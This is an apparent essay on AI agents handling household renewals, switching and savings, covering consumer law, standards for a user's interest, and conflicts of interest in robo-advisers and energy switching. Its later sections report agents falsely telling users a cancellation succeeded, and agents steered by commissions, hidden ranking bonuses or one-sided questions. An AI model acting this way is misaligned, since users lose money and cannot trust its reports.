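Lawyers call an arrangement like the couple's streaming subscription a *negative option*. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as any sales term under which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which the FTC relied on in part against Amazon, requires online sellers to get clear consent before charging people this way and to provide a simple way to cancel.

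The FTC tried to go further in 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the decision brought back a 1973 rule, which covers only plans in which a company announces each delivery in advance and sends it unless the customer objects. The FTC started again in March 2026, but it published no draft and asked the public whether a new rule was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Some local governments have acted on their own. Since 1 October, New York City has required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

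Britain will introduce broader rules in January 2027. Businesses will have to give clearer information before people sign up, send regular reminders and make it easy to leave. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a free trial or a long contract renews. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM starts roll out of 'everyday fixes' on the cost of living* (2026) sets out these plans and estimates that British consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want.

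Britain's draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* apply only to contracts made once the new regime has begun, so they would not cover a subscription that someone forgot about in 2025. Draft government guidance also excludes utilities, telecoms and financial services, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. In early December 2026, the regulations still needed Parliament's approval.

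In the European Union, consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online. Since June 2026, EU law has also required sellers to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on the website or app where they made the sale. These rules help people who regret signing up soon after they do it, but not someone who notices a streaming charge months later.

All of these rules keep automatic renewal as the default. A stricter rule could end subscriptions periodically unless customers chose to continue. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring this choice every six months would cut the extra revenue from inattention by 45%. Such a rule would also interrupt services that people want but forget to renew. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, has defended automatic renewal for "lowering transaction costs and ensuring consumers receive uninterrupted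 service", according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*. The couple would lose little if their streaming service lapsed while they were on holiday, but a lapse in their home insurance could be ruinous.

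## What counts as the user's interest when the user has said nothing

The couple told their agent to "look after all this" without saying what doing it well would mean. When their insurance comes up for renewal, the agent needs some standard for choosing whether to let the policy renew, switch to another or ask the couple. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this problem to writing a contract. Nobody can list in advance what they would want in every situation, so someone has to decide when an agent should fill the gaps and when it should leave the decision to its user.

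### Four standards

An agent could follow any of these standards when its user is silent:

- *Literal instruction*: do what the user's words say and nothing else.
- *Past behaviour*: do what the user's earlier choices suggest they prefer.
- *Informed choice*: do what the user would choose if they knew the relevant facts and paid attention.
- *Welfare*: do what other people judge to be good for the user.

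All four appear in a longer list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

A literal reading of the user's instructions gives no answer on matters the user never mentioned, so in practice the terms of the seller's contract apply. A literal reading can also fail when the user has given an instruction. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. An agent that inferred what the traveller meant would have served them better, because they had a view about layovers but didn't state it. The couple, however, have never thought about their savings account, so they have no unstated view for an agent to infer.

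An agent can observe a user's past behaviour, which can be more informative than instructions. Ellis and Huang asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of people's choices in a new set of lotteries. An agent given only the instructions predicted 71%, and one with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two of the less obvious earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions.

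Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the informed-choice standard in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They aim for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time, even if the person never actually does so. The standard doesn't require foresight, so a saver who picks the best account in March has made no mistake if a better one opens in June.

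Ludwig and colleagues define a person's error as the choice they make minus the choice they would make on reflection. Someone who saves 3% of their pay but would save 8% on reflection has an error of minus five percentage points. An agent that relies on past behaviour assumes these errors are close to zero. An employer that raises the default contribution for everyone assumes that most people err in the same direction. Estimating each person's error separately would be better, but nobody can observe the choice a person would have made on reflection. Gabriel objects that the agent therefore has to apply a corrective filter to the choices it observes, and that something other than those choices has to justify the filter.

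The welfare standard relies on what is known about people's needs, such as health, security and social ties. It could stop an agent from helping a gambler empty a savings account, even if the gambler knew all the facts and still wanted to. But the provider of a consumer agent would usually have to judge what is good for the user. OpenAI raises a related objection in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society.

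Providers can also mix the standards. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to weigh a user's request, deeper aims, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions and long-term wellbeing, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The list is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide how to balance these considerations.

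### How an agent can copy its user's inertia

An agent trained on past choices may learn to do what its user would have done without it. If a household has renewed its insurance six years in a row, renewal is an excellent prediction for the seventh year, but the household may have hired the agent to break that habit.

An agent's accuracy in predicting what users will do is weak evidence that it serves their interests. Most of the Medicare members kept even the plans that suited them worst, so an agent that predicted everyone would stay would usually have been right about them. Acting on that prediction would have kept them in those plans.

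Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they buy only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. It has correctly predicted what the owner will eat, but it has undone their attempt to eat less. More data of the same kind would improve the predictions without showing what the owner wants.

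Some choices are better evidence of a user's interests than others. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to depart from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects come at different times. Home insurance that renews automatically arguably involves all five. The lottery experiment involved active choices, which is one reason its results don't carry over to a record of renewals. Even with active choices, Ellis and Huang, who measured success by what people later chose, note that present bias could make those later choices a poor guide to true preferences.

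An agent could therefore give more weight to occasions when its user compared offers or cancelled something than to years of automatic payments. It could also try to correct for known biases, although *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that this fails if the designers' list of biases is incomplete.

### A gym, an insurer and a pension

A user pays $40 a month for a gym, last went in February and still has "gym" in the calendar every Monday. The contract is about to renew for a year, at $480. An agent that follows instructions literally would cancel if told to "cancel anything I don't use" and renew if told to "keep everything running", but the same person might have typed either. The user's past behaviour could support either choice, because they have stopped going but kept paying. They may still be paying because they hope to go back, forgot to cancel or want to keep the option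 open.

The informed-choice standard is ambiguous here too. If the user always acted on their considered judgement, they might go twice a week and the membership would be good value, but the actual user probably won't go. The standard makes sense only if it means what the user, paying attention, would choose given their actual habits. At $15 a visit without a membership, they should keep it only if they are likely to go at least three times a month, or if paying for it might get them to go. Other people's views of welfare don't settle the matter either, since a doctor might want the user to keep the membership and a debt adviser might want them to cancel it.

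The agent should ask the user, and mention the date of the last visit and the $480. If the user doesn't answer, it should prefer the option that is easier to undo. That means cancelling if the user could rejoin at the same price, but possibly renewing if cancelling would permanently lose them an old discount.

The insurance case depends more on missing facts. Suppose a rival insurer would save the couple $80 a year but refuses 20 more of every 100 valid claims than their current insurer does. If they have a 5% chance each year of a $6,000 claim, the extra refusals cost them $60 a year on average (0.05 × 0.20 × 6,000). Switching leaves them $20 a year better off on average, but it also adds a 1% chance each year of bearing a $6,000 loss they thought they had insured, and people buy insurance to avoid such losses.

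An agent told to find a cheaper deal would switch if it took the words literally. The couple's past behaviour doesn't help if they have never made a claim. Gabriel points out that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people have faced, which often excludes emergencies. Informed choice works well here because most people would want to know about the refused claims, and the agent may be able to find out about them. A cautious adviser would probably recommend staying for the same reason. The agent still wouldn't know how much risk the couple will accept to save $80, but a question or two could help it estimate that.

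Raising a user's pension contributions can leave them worse off if they have credit card debt. Suppose the card charges 22% interest, the user's employer adds 50 cents to each extra dollar they save, and the pension's investments grow by 5% a year. If the user puts $100 into the pension, it becomes $150 at once, about $165 after two years and about $174 after three. If they use the $100 to pay off part of the card balance, they avoid a debt that would have grown to about $149 after two years and $182 after three. The better choice therefore depends on how soon the user would otherwise clear the card. Without the employer's money, paying off the card is better from the start. These sums leave out tax and the difficulty of withdrawing pension savings in an emergency.

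An instruction to "build up my pension" doesn't mention the card. A contribution rate that the user has never changed may only be the employer's default, and a pension adviser who can't see the debt would recommend saving more. Ludwig and colleagues add that a person's awareness of an increase in contributions affects the outcome. Someone who doesn't know about it has less money at the end of the month and may borrow more. An agent that raised contributions without telling the user could therefore add to the debt that made the increase a bad idea.

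In Save More Tomorrow, a scheme by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees talked to a financial consultant about how much to save. Of these employees, 28% raised their contributions immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. No single default would have matched all of these decisions.

Informed choice gives the most convincing answer in all three cases, though the agent often needs to ask a question to apply it. The other standards still matter. A clear instruction should normally override the agent's guess about what the user would have said, and active past choices are evidence for that guess. Other people's judgement of the user's welfare is a reason to stop and check before doing something that could cause serious harm, but a much weaker reason to make major changes to the user's life without asking.

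### Wanting something and authorising its purchase

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) distinguishes knowing what a user wants from having the authority to buy it. A user may want a hundred things and be able to afford ten. An agent that correctly identified all hundred and bought them could empty the account. Keeping the authority to buy lets the user decide which wants to satisfy.

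An agent can also remain authorised to do something the user no longer wants. If a user set up a standing instruction two years ago to renew their gym membership, the agent is still authorised to renew it even if they have since given up the gym for sea swimming.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with incomplete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail. The agent may choose the courier, because agents have *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. If the instruction sets a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, paying $95 for a more reliable service would probably be reasonable even if another service cost $75. Paying $150 would exceed the agent's authority. Under most European civil law, such an act generally doesn't bind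 the person the agent represents, although there are exceptions where the other party had reason to believe that the agent was authorised (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*).

The couple's instruction plausibly covers cancelling the streaming service that one of them tried for free. It's less clear that it covers changing insurers, which requires authority both to cancel the old policy and to buy a new one. An agent with only one of these could leave the house uninsured or the couple paying for two policies.

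Many people seem to want AI to help with the work but want to make the decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, participants favoured letting AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who expected to save money on a task were more willing to automate it, but that doesn't mean they agreed to every purchase that would save money.

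An agent that lacks the authority to act should still tell the user about better options. The bank adviser who said, "You didn't tell me what to do," may have been right not to move the money without permission, but could still have mentioned that better rates existed.

### Better off by $520, worse off by $120

Suppose a saver with $20,000 in an account that pays 1.0% lets an agent move the money. The agent chooses a partner bank that pays the agent's provider a commission, although a better account with the same protection and access is available.

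| Account | Rate | Interest in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current account | 1.0% | $200 |
| Partner bank | 3.6% | $720 |
| Best available | 4.2% | $840 |

The saver earns $520 a year more than they would by doing nothing, but $120 less than they could have earned. Whether the agent acted loyally depends partly on which baseline one uses.

The provider can reasonably compare the result with doing nothing, because the saver had left the money at 1.0% and would probably have kept it there. Building an agent costs money, and if commissions pay for it, people who would never pay a fee can use it. If the agent had found the 4.2% account and charged an open fee of $120, the saver would have ended up with the same $720.

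The difficulty of searching is another reason not to judge an agent simply against the best option. No agent can check every account, and the highest advertised rate may fall after three months or come with limits on withdrawals. An agent that searches properly and misses the best account has not been disloyal. But this defence is weaker for software than for a person, because a program can compare many more accounts with little extra effort. It fails completely if the agent found the 4.2% account and passed over it because the other bank paid commission.

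The do-nothing baseline is also far too easy to meet. Moving the money to an account paying 1.1% would leave the saver $20 a year better off, so it would pass. The less interest a saver earns now, the more an agent can divert while still leaving them better off, so the people whom banks have treated worst would get the least protection against their agents.

Riedl and Desai use a similar example. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user may be happy to have paid less than the limit, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai think a loyal agent passes on the full benefit of what it finds, even when the user would have accepted a worse deal.

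A hidden payment can also cost the saver more than it earns the provider, which weakens the argument that the saver is merely paying for a service. Suppose the partner bank pays the provider $40 a year. If the provider instead charged an open fee of $60 and used the 4.2% account, the saver would keep $780 and the provider would earn $20 more. An open fee also lets the saver compare providers or refuse it, and it doesn't give the provider a reason to prefer one bank over another.

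The $520 is a good measure of whether the saver gained from having the agent. A stricter test for loyalty compares what the saver earned with what the best suitable account that the agent found, or would have found in a reasonable search, would have earned, less any fee the saver had agreed to pay. By that test, the agent was disloyal if it chose the partner for the commission, even though the saver is $520 better off. It would have been loyal if it had told the saver about both accounts and the commission, and the saver had then chosen the partner.

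### Should an agent correct its user's habits?

An agent that followed the informed-choice standard would sometimes act against its user's habits. It might cancel an unused gym membership or move money into savings before the user could spend it. Some people want to make their own decisions, including bad ones, so they would object even if the agent were right every time.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an agent may pursue the goal a person has given it while gradually reducing the person's ability to change that goal. Someone who asks an agent to maximise savings, and then never sees a bill or compares a price again, may find it hard to notice when the goal no longer suits them. On this view, people need the ability to refuse, leave and revise their aims as well as good results. A more ordinary danger is that a provider can defend almost any profitable action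 as what the user would have wanted on reflection, and the user will struggle to prove otherwise.

One reply is that users can reverse what they don't like. OpenAI's guidance for its models similarly favours reversible actions and avoiding bad surprises. Reversal protects the couple if an agent cancels a streaming service, because they could restart it in a minute. It offers less protection for a pension contribution, which the user can stop but often can't take back, or for an old insurance policy that is no longer on sale. It also depends on people noticing the change. Ludwig and colleagues call easy opt-out an incomplete answer to the charge of paternalism, because people may go along with a default mindlessly or in confusion. If staying with a bank is weak evidence that someone likes it, the same is true of leaving an agent's correction in place.

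A stronger reply is that people can choose in advance which habits they want corrected. The internet customer who always meant to switch next month could tell an agent to switch whenever doing so would save more than $100 a year. The agent would then be carrying out the customer's own plan. In Save More Tomorrow, employees likewise chose in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions.

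This reply works only if the user really chose the mandate. Accepting a preinstalled setting called "optimise my finances" is closer to accepting another default. Even a carefully chosen mandate can become outdated when its user loses a job or has a child, so it needs a review date and a safe fallback if the user ignores the review.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether people's choices are close to what they would want on reflection by giving a small random sample of them more information and seeing how many change their minds. A provider could use this method to check whether users who don't correct the agent agree with its choices. It would show some users what the agent had cancelled, what it had cost and what the alternatives were, and require them to say whether they wanted it back. If 3 in 100 wanted their gym membership back, the agent's rule would probably suit most users.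 If 40 did, many users who hadn't complained would probably want theirs back too.

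## What earlier switching services and automated advisers did for passive customers

Companies were acting by default for inattentive customers long before AI agents could shop. *Robo-advisers*, which invest people's money according to a formula, adjust portfolios without asking about each trade. Automatic switching services moved British households between energy suppliers. Both had mandates similar to those people now give AI agents, and in several cases there is good evidence of who gained.

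### Three automated portfolios

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser from the American brokerage Charles Schwab, advertised no advisory fee and no hidden fees. By default it kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's money in cash, depending on the portfolio, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022). Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

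A client with $100,000 in the service might have held $10,000 of it in cash. If that cash would have earned 2.5 percentage points more in other investments, the client lost $250 a year. A rival robo-adviser charging a typical fee of 0.25% would have collected the same amount, but the loss didn't appear on a statement as a fee would.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, brought a case against three Schwab subsidiaries. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. The SEC found, in an order quoted by ThinkAdvisor,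 that Schwab had set the amounts in advance to guarantee its bank a minimum income.

Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was about disclosure, and the settlement did not prohibit Schwab from holding clients' cash at its own bank. Under Schwab's published terms, clients consent to this arrangement by enrolling in the service.

On 12 April 2019 SoFi Wealth, another robo-adviser, sold other companies' funds in about 20,000 client accounts and put the money into two new funds sponsored by its parent company, SoFi. Clients who did nothing became some of the new funds' first investors. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds or that it was using their money to help market the SoFi brand. It also had not disclosed that a large investment on the funds' second day of trading would make the funds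 more attractive to the market.

The sales also had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered, and this is hard to reconcile with its defence that it was improving their portfolios. In September 2019 SoFi told clients that it would credit them for capital gains taxes they might have incurred (InvestmentNews, *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs*, 2019). Two years later the SEC charged SoFi Wealth with breaching its *fiduciary duty*, the duty of loyalty that American investment advisers already owe their clients. SoFi Wealth settled, again without admitting or denying the findings, and paid a $300,000 penalty, about $15 per account.

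Wealthfront was more open about what it was doing. The company had criticised other robo-advisers for selling their own products, but in February 2018 it launched a fund of its own, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy* (2018). It automatically put up to 20% of accounts worth more than $100,000 into the fund unless clients logged in and declined, as InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* explains. The fund charged 0.50% a year, so a client with 20% of a $100,000 account in the fund paid $100 a year.

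Customers complained on social media, and Wealthfront halved the charge on its risk parity fund within two months. Its chief executive, Andy Rachleff, said in Financial Planning's *Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash* that the reaction had surprised the company, which thought its price was already better than those available elsewhere. Wealthfront (2018) attributed the cut to the fund's growth. The fund already held close to $500 million, on which the original charge would have earned about $2.5 million a year.

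The lower charge applied to everyone in the fund, so the clients who complained also saved money for those who had not noticed it. But the complaints did not change the default. By October the fund had lost 8.65% since February, compared with 2.55% for a similar fund from the investment firm AQR, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront risk parity fund accused of underperforming* (2018). Eight months of poor returns are weak evidence of Wealthfront's motives, and the conflict of interest would have been the same if the fund had done well.

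### Pension managers and their own funds

A provider can also favour its own products by not removing them. Investment companies that run 401(k) plans for American employers often influence which funds employees can choose, and many of these companies sell their own funds. In *It Pays to Set the Menu* (2016), Veronika Pool, Clemens Sialm and Irina Stefanescu examined which funds these companies added to and removed from pension menus.

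A fund that performs badly normally risks losing its place on a plan's menu. Pool and her colleagues found that past performance had less influence on whether a fund was removed when it belonged to the company running the plan. They also looked at how these funds performed afterwards and found no sign that the companies had kept their own weak funds because they knew more about the funds' prospects.

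Employees could have avoided the problem by putting their money in other funds on the menu, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. An agent could similarly keep a partner on its list of recommended banks or insurers after the partner's rates have fallen. This requires no visible act, and a user who sees only the list won't know which companies should have replaced the partner.

### When a commission changes the advice

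Commissions don't always corrupt advice, and the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have used a series of mathematical models to study when they do. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), an adviser recommends one of two products, only one of which suits the customer. The adviser is better informed than the customer about which one that is, and cares somewhat about being right, because bad advice can lead to complaints, lawsuits, lost business or a guilty conscience.

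Suppose recommending the suitable product, A or B, is worth $100 to an adviser. Without commissions, the adviser recommends A whenever *p*, the chance that A suits the customer, is above 50%. If A's seller offers a $40 commission, recommending A is worth 100*p* + 40 to the adviser and recommending B is worth 100(1 − *p*), so the adviser recommends A whenever *p* is above 30%. The commission changes the advice only when *p* is between 30% and 50%, and those customers would probably be better off with B.

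More generally, the adviser's threshold is:

½ − (A's commission − B's commission) ÷ (2 × the value of being right)

If B's seller also pays $40, the threshold returns to 50% and the advice is unbiased. Customers may still pay for both commissions through higher prices. The threshold also depends on how much the adviser cares about being right. If being right is worth $400 to the adviser, a $40 commission on A alone lowers the threshold only to 45%. If it is worth less than $40, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

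Passive customers who never check whether a product suited them won't complain or leave if it didn't, so an adviser gains less from recommending a suitable one. The same commission can therefore distort the advice they get more than it distorts the advice given to attentive customers.

Competition between sellers limits the distortion if it makes their commissions similar, but it doesn't always do so, because a seller with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission. Inderst and Ottaviani point out that this can be useful, because it directs customers towards products that are cheaper to supply. Capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can therefore do more harm than good.

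Customers can also protect themselves by being suspicious. In a related paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani compare wary customers, who expect some bias, with naive ones, who think the advice is impartial. Wary customers will pay less for whatever the adviser recommends, which gives sellers a reason to limit the bias. Commissions can then be useful, because they reward advisers for finding out what each customer needs. Sellers can charge naive customers high prices and use some of the money to pay advisers high commissions, while the advice appears to be free. Competition reduces this exploitation, but firms have little reason to educate naive customers.

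Schwab's clients resembled the naive customers, since they saw no advisory fee and didn't know how Schwab had set the amount of cash. An agent that buys without asking further weakens the protection customers get from being wary, because they can't reject its choice beforehand as they could an adviser's recommendation. They can be wary only when choosing the agent or reviewing what it did.

### Automatic energy switching in Britain

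British households could choose between energy switching services that charged them a fee and services that took commission from suppliers. The *Third-Party Intermediaries market review* (2026) by Ofgem, the energy regulator, describes how these services use an algorithm to move customers to a new tariff when preset conditions are met, for example when a cheaper tariff appears.

Flipper, which entered the market in 2016, charged its users £25 a year. It searched the market every quarter and switched them only if they would save at least £50, according to Kubiak (2017), in *Pay upfront energy switching site Flipper enters administration*. A user who saved exactly £50 was £25 better off after the fee. Of ten services that Cornwall Insight, an energy consultancy, counted around 2019, only two charged their users, and most of the others earned commission. Together the ten had just over 160,000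 customers. By September 2021 the largest, Look After My Bills, had more than half a million, Utility Week reported.

Commission gave these services a reason to favour some suppliers over others. It also rewarded the switch itself, so a service earned nothing by telling customers they already had the best deal. In 2022 a House of Commons committee wrote to the companies about evidence that some intermediaries had steered customers to whichever supplier paid the most. The BEIS Committee's *The role of third-party intermediaries in the energy retail market* (2022) adds that this helped reckless suppliers grow quickly by undercutting responsible ones. *Regulating Third-Party Intermediaries in the retail energy market* (2025), from the government's energy department (DESNZ), also refers to past "anti-consumer behaviour" by commission-driven switching services. But neither document measures how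 often it happened, and Ofgem says evidence of harm from intermediaries is more limited for households than for businesses.

Charging users removed the conflict over commission but did not protect them from bad choices. When wholesale energy prices rose sharply in 2021, many cheap suppliers failed, and 18,000 of Flipper's customers were caught up in the process of moving to a new supplier, according to Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading*. Flipper looked for low prices, as its customers wanted, but a low price can be a sign that a supplier is taking too much risk.

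Flipper went into administration in 2017. The utility company Wessex Water rescued it within days, but it closed during the energy crisis. Its history doesn't prove that charging users can't work, because the crisis also stopped most commission-funded switching.

Few of the people who most needed automatic switching used it. Ofgem's *Consumer Engagement Survey* (2020) found that 26% of consumers had heard of these services but only 2% had signed up to one. Use was higher among people already active in the market, and the survey concluded that the services were not reaching new groups. Signing up requires a decision, so inertia can keep passive customers from using a service that would switch for them.

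DESNZ attributes the later decline of automatic switching partly to Britain's cap on default energy prices and to a ban on cheap tariffs for new customers only. Like the ban on loyalty penalties in insurance, these rules help customers who do nothing, but they also reduce the savings that a switching service can offer. The government now plans to make Ofgem the regulator of energy intermediaries. The consumer group Which? has asked it to examine whether users of automatic switching understand how the services make decisions for them.

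### Letters that persuaded people to switch

Ofgem had more success with passive customers when it approached them directly. In 2018 and 2019 it ran five randomised trials with customers of three large suppliers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years. It sent them three letters showing how much they could save with a specially negotiated tariff (Ofgem, 2019). Unless they objected, their supplier passed their details to energyhelpline, an independent price comparison service. They could then switch by phone or online without looking up how much energy they used.

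| Trial | Switched after receiving letters | Switched without letters |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, letters from own supplier | 27% | 3% |
| Second trial | 24% | 4% |
| Third trial | 30% | 5% |
| New offer six months after the first | 14% | 2% |
| Offer from a smaller supplier | 19% | 4% |

Ofgem had to exclude about 29% of both the main group and the control group from the second trial because of problems with the data. Since the rate was about the same in both groups, the exclusions probably don't explain the difference between them. The similar results with three suppliers are also reassuring.

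Customers who switched in the first trial saved about £300 on average, according to Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal*. Across all versions of the letter, including one from Ofgem, 22.4% of those contacted switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. If the extra switchers saved the average amount, the letters saved about £60 per household contacted. The letters also reached people whom online services often miss. Roughly seven in ten of those who switched through energyhelpline did so by phone, and almost a quarter of those in the first trial were over 75.

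Like the saver who earned an extra $520, the customers usually gained without getting the best price. In most trials they could have found a cheaper tariff elsewhere, yet about 70% of switchers in the second and third trials chose the one named in the letters. When Ofgem left out the named tariff, switching fell from 24% to 17.5% in the second trial and from 29.5% to 24.5% in the third. Naming one option helped more people leave a poor default, but it also gave whoever picked that option great influence over where they went, which a provider paid by commission could sell.

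Some of the effect lasted. Ofgem followed about 49,000 customers from the first trial for another 17 months. In that time, 63% of those who had switched after receiving the letters switched again. Among those who had received the letters but not switched, 33% switched during the same period. The people who responded to the letters may have been more willing to switch in the first place, so the letters didn't necessarily cause the whole difference.

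Even in the most successful trial, about 70% of customers did not switch. Yet few objected to the transfer of their details, which happened unless they opted out. In the third trial, only 510 of the 100,000 customers due to receive letters did so. The government's business department, BEIS, later proposed to consult on testing *opt-out switching*, in which inactive households would move to a new tariff unless they refused. The charity Citizens Advice supported schemes that people choose to join but considered opt-out switching "far more challenging". Opt-out switching could reach the customers who ignored all three letters, but they would also be the least likely to notice if their new supplier was a bad choice.

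## How an agent's provider can steer renewals, switches and investments

Ofgem's letters named one tariff, and most people who switched chose it. An agent's provider has similar influence over every decision the agent makes, and can use that influence long before the agent makes a choice.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as how much a commercial arrangement changes the chance that a system recommends or selects a product. If an agent would move 30 of every 100 savers to a bank without a deal and 55 with one, the influence is 25 percentage points. This influence is steering only for the savers who would have been better off with another account. Under this definition, a provider can influence a choice without showing the user anything that looks like an advert.

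### From the search to the report

An agent can choose only among the options it fetches. If it collects renewal quotes from four insurers that pay its provider, it can compare those four fairly and still miss the cheapest policy on the market. Anyone who checked the agent's reasoning would find nothing wrong, because the missing insurer doesn't appear in it. There may also be an innocent reason for the short list, since some insurers may not give quotes to outside software. The pension managers who kept their own weak funds on the menu had the same kind of control over employees' options.

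A provider can also steer how an agent ranks options by adding a hidden bonus to a partner's offer. In the savings example, a bonus of 0.7 percentage points would lift the partner bank's 3.6% above the rival's 4.2%. The size of the bonus limits the damage, because the partner would still lose to an account paying 4.4%. A provider can influence the ranking less directly by changing the order in which the agent's model reads the options. In the simulated shops of *CAVEAT* (2026), sponsored slots reduced how often one OpenAI model bought the best option from 100% to 63%. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) suggest that position may matter less than the displayed details when an agent does the searching, but they add that this depends on the agent's configuration, which the provider usually sets.

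The agent's questions can also favour a partner. If the partner bank has an excellent app but a poor rate, the agent can ask the couple how much they value a good app and never mention the rate. Their honest answer will then point to the partner. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, found that such one-sided questions led to more sponsored choices in a simulation. A provider can also decide when the agent must ask. For example, it might require approval to move money out of a partner bank but not to move money in, and either rule could seem a sensible precaution.

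A provider can profit from the timing of an action even if the agent eventually makes the right choice. If an agent looks for a new insurer the day after the old policy renews, the user will be locked in or face a cancellation fee. Whether a provider gains from acting too often or too rarely depends on how it earns its money. British energy switching services that earned commission on each switch had a reason to switch people too often, whereas a provider that takes a percentage of a savings balance has a reason to leave the money where it is. With investments, a provider paid per trade gains from frequent trading. If rearranging a portfolio costs the user $15 each time, doing it monthly instead of yearly costs an extra $165 a year. Inaction is harder to spot than excessive trading because there is no transaction to question.

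The provider also chooses the agent's default settings. These might include how much the agent can spend without approval, whether it considers only "trusted partners", and whether its authority ends after a year or continues until the user withdraws it. Schwab's cash allocation was one such setting. Many users will probably keep the defaults, as most of the new employees in Madrian and Shea's study did.

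Finally, the provider decides what the agent reports afterwards. Telling the saver whose money went to the partner bank "You earned $520 more this year" would be true, but it would leave out the further $120 they could have earned. Reports can also be false. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on simulated bookings and cancellations. Some of the simulated websites were designed to talk the agent out of cancelling. Agents failed to cancel on these sites in 440 cases, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that it had succeeded. Nobody was paying for these false reports, so they were errors rather than steering.

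### How providers earn money from purchases

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* distinguishes "bowling-shoe" shopping agents, which the platform where the sale takes place provides, as a bowling alley rents out shoes, from "bring-your-own" agents, which customers bring with them. Bowling-shoe agents need almost no setup, but the platform has a strong incentive to make them put its interests first.

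Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is an agent of the first kind. Amazon sells its own products, takes fees from other companies that sell on its site, and charges sellers for prominent places in its search results. Its earnings can therefore depend on which product the agent picks as well as on whether the customer buys. This gives Amazon a motive to steer customers, but it isn't evidence that Alexa for Shopping does so. Amazon also has a reason to keep customers happy enough to let the agent reorder for them.

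OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*. Advertisers pay each time someone sees or clicks an advert, and OpenAI's auction favours adverts that are relevant to the conversation. It may also use a person's past chats to choose which ones to show. Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies' own documents said about advertising and shopping in May 2026:

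| Service | Advertising or shopping feature | What the company says about it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers for some users of the Free and Go plans | Ads are labelled and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers | A short introduction explains why the ad is relevant |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries inside the AI summary | Google's existing ad auctions select them |
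| Meta AI | Help with finding products | Chats may be used to personalise ads elsewhere on Meta |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the service | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, and no influence by advertisers on responses |
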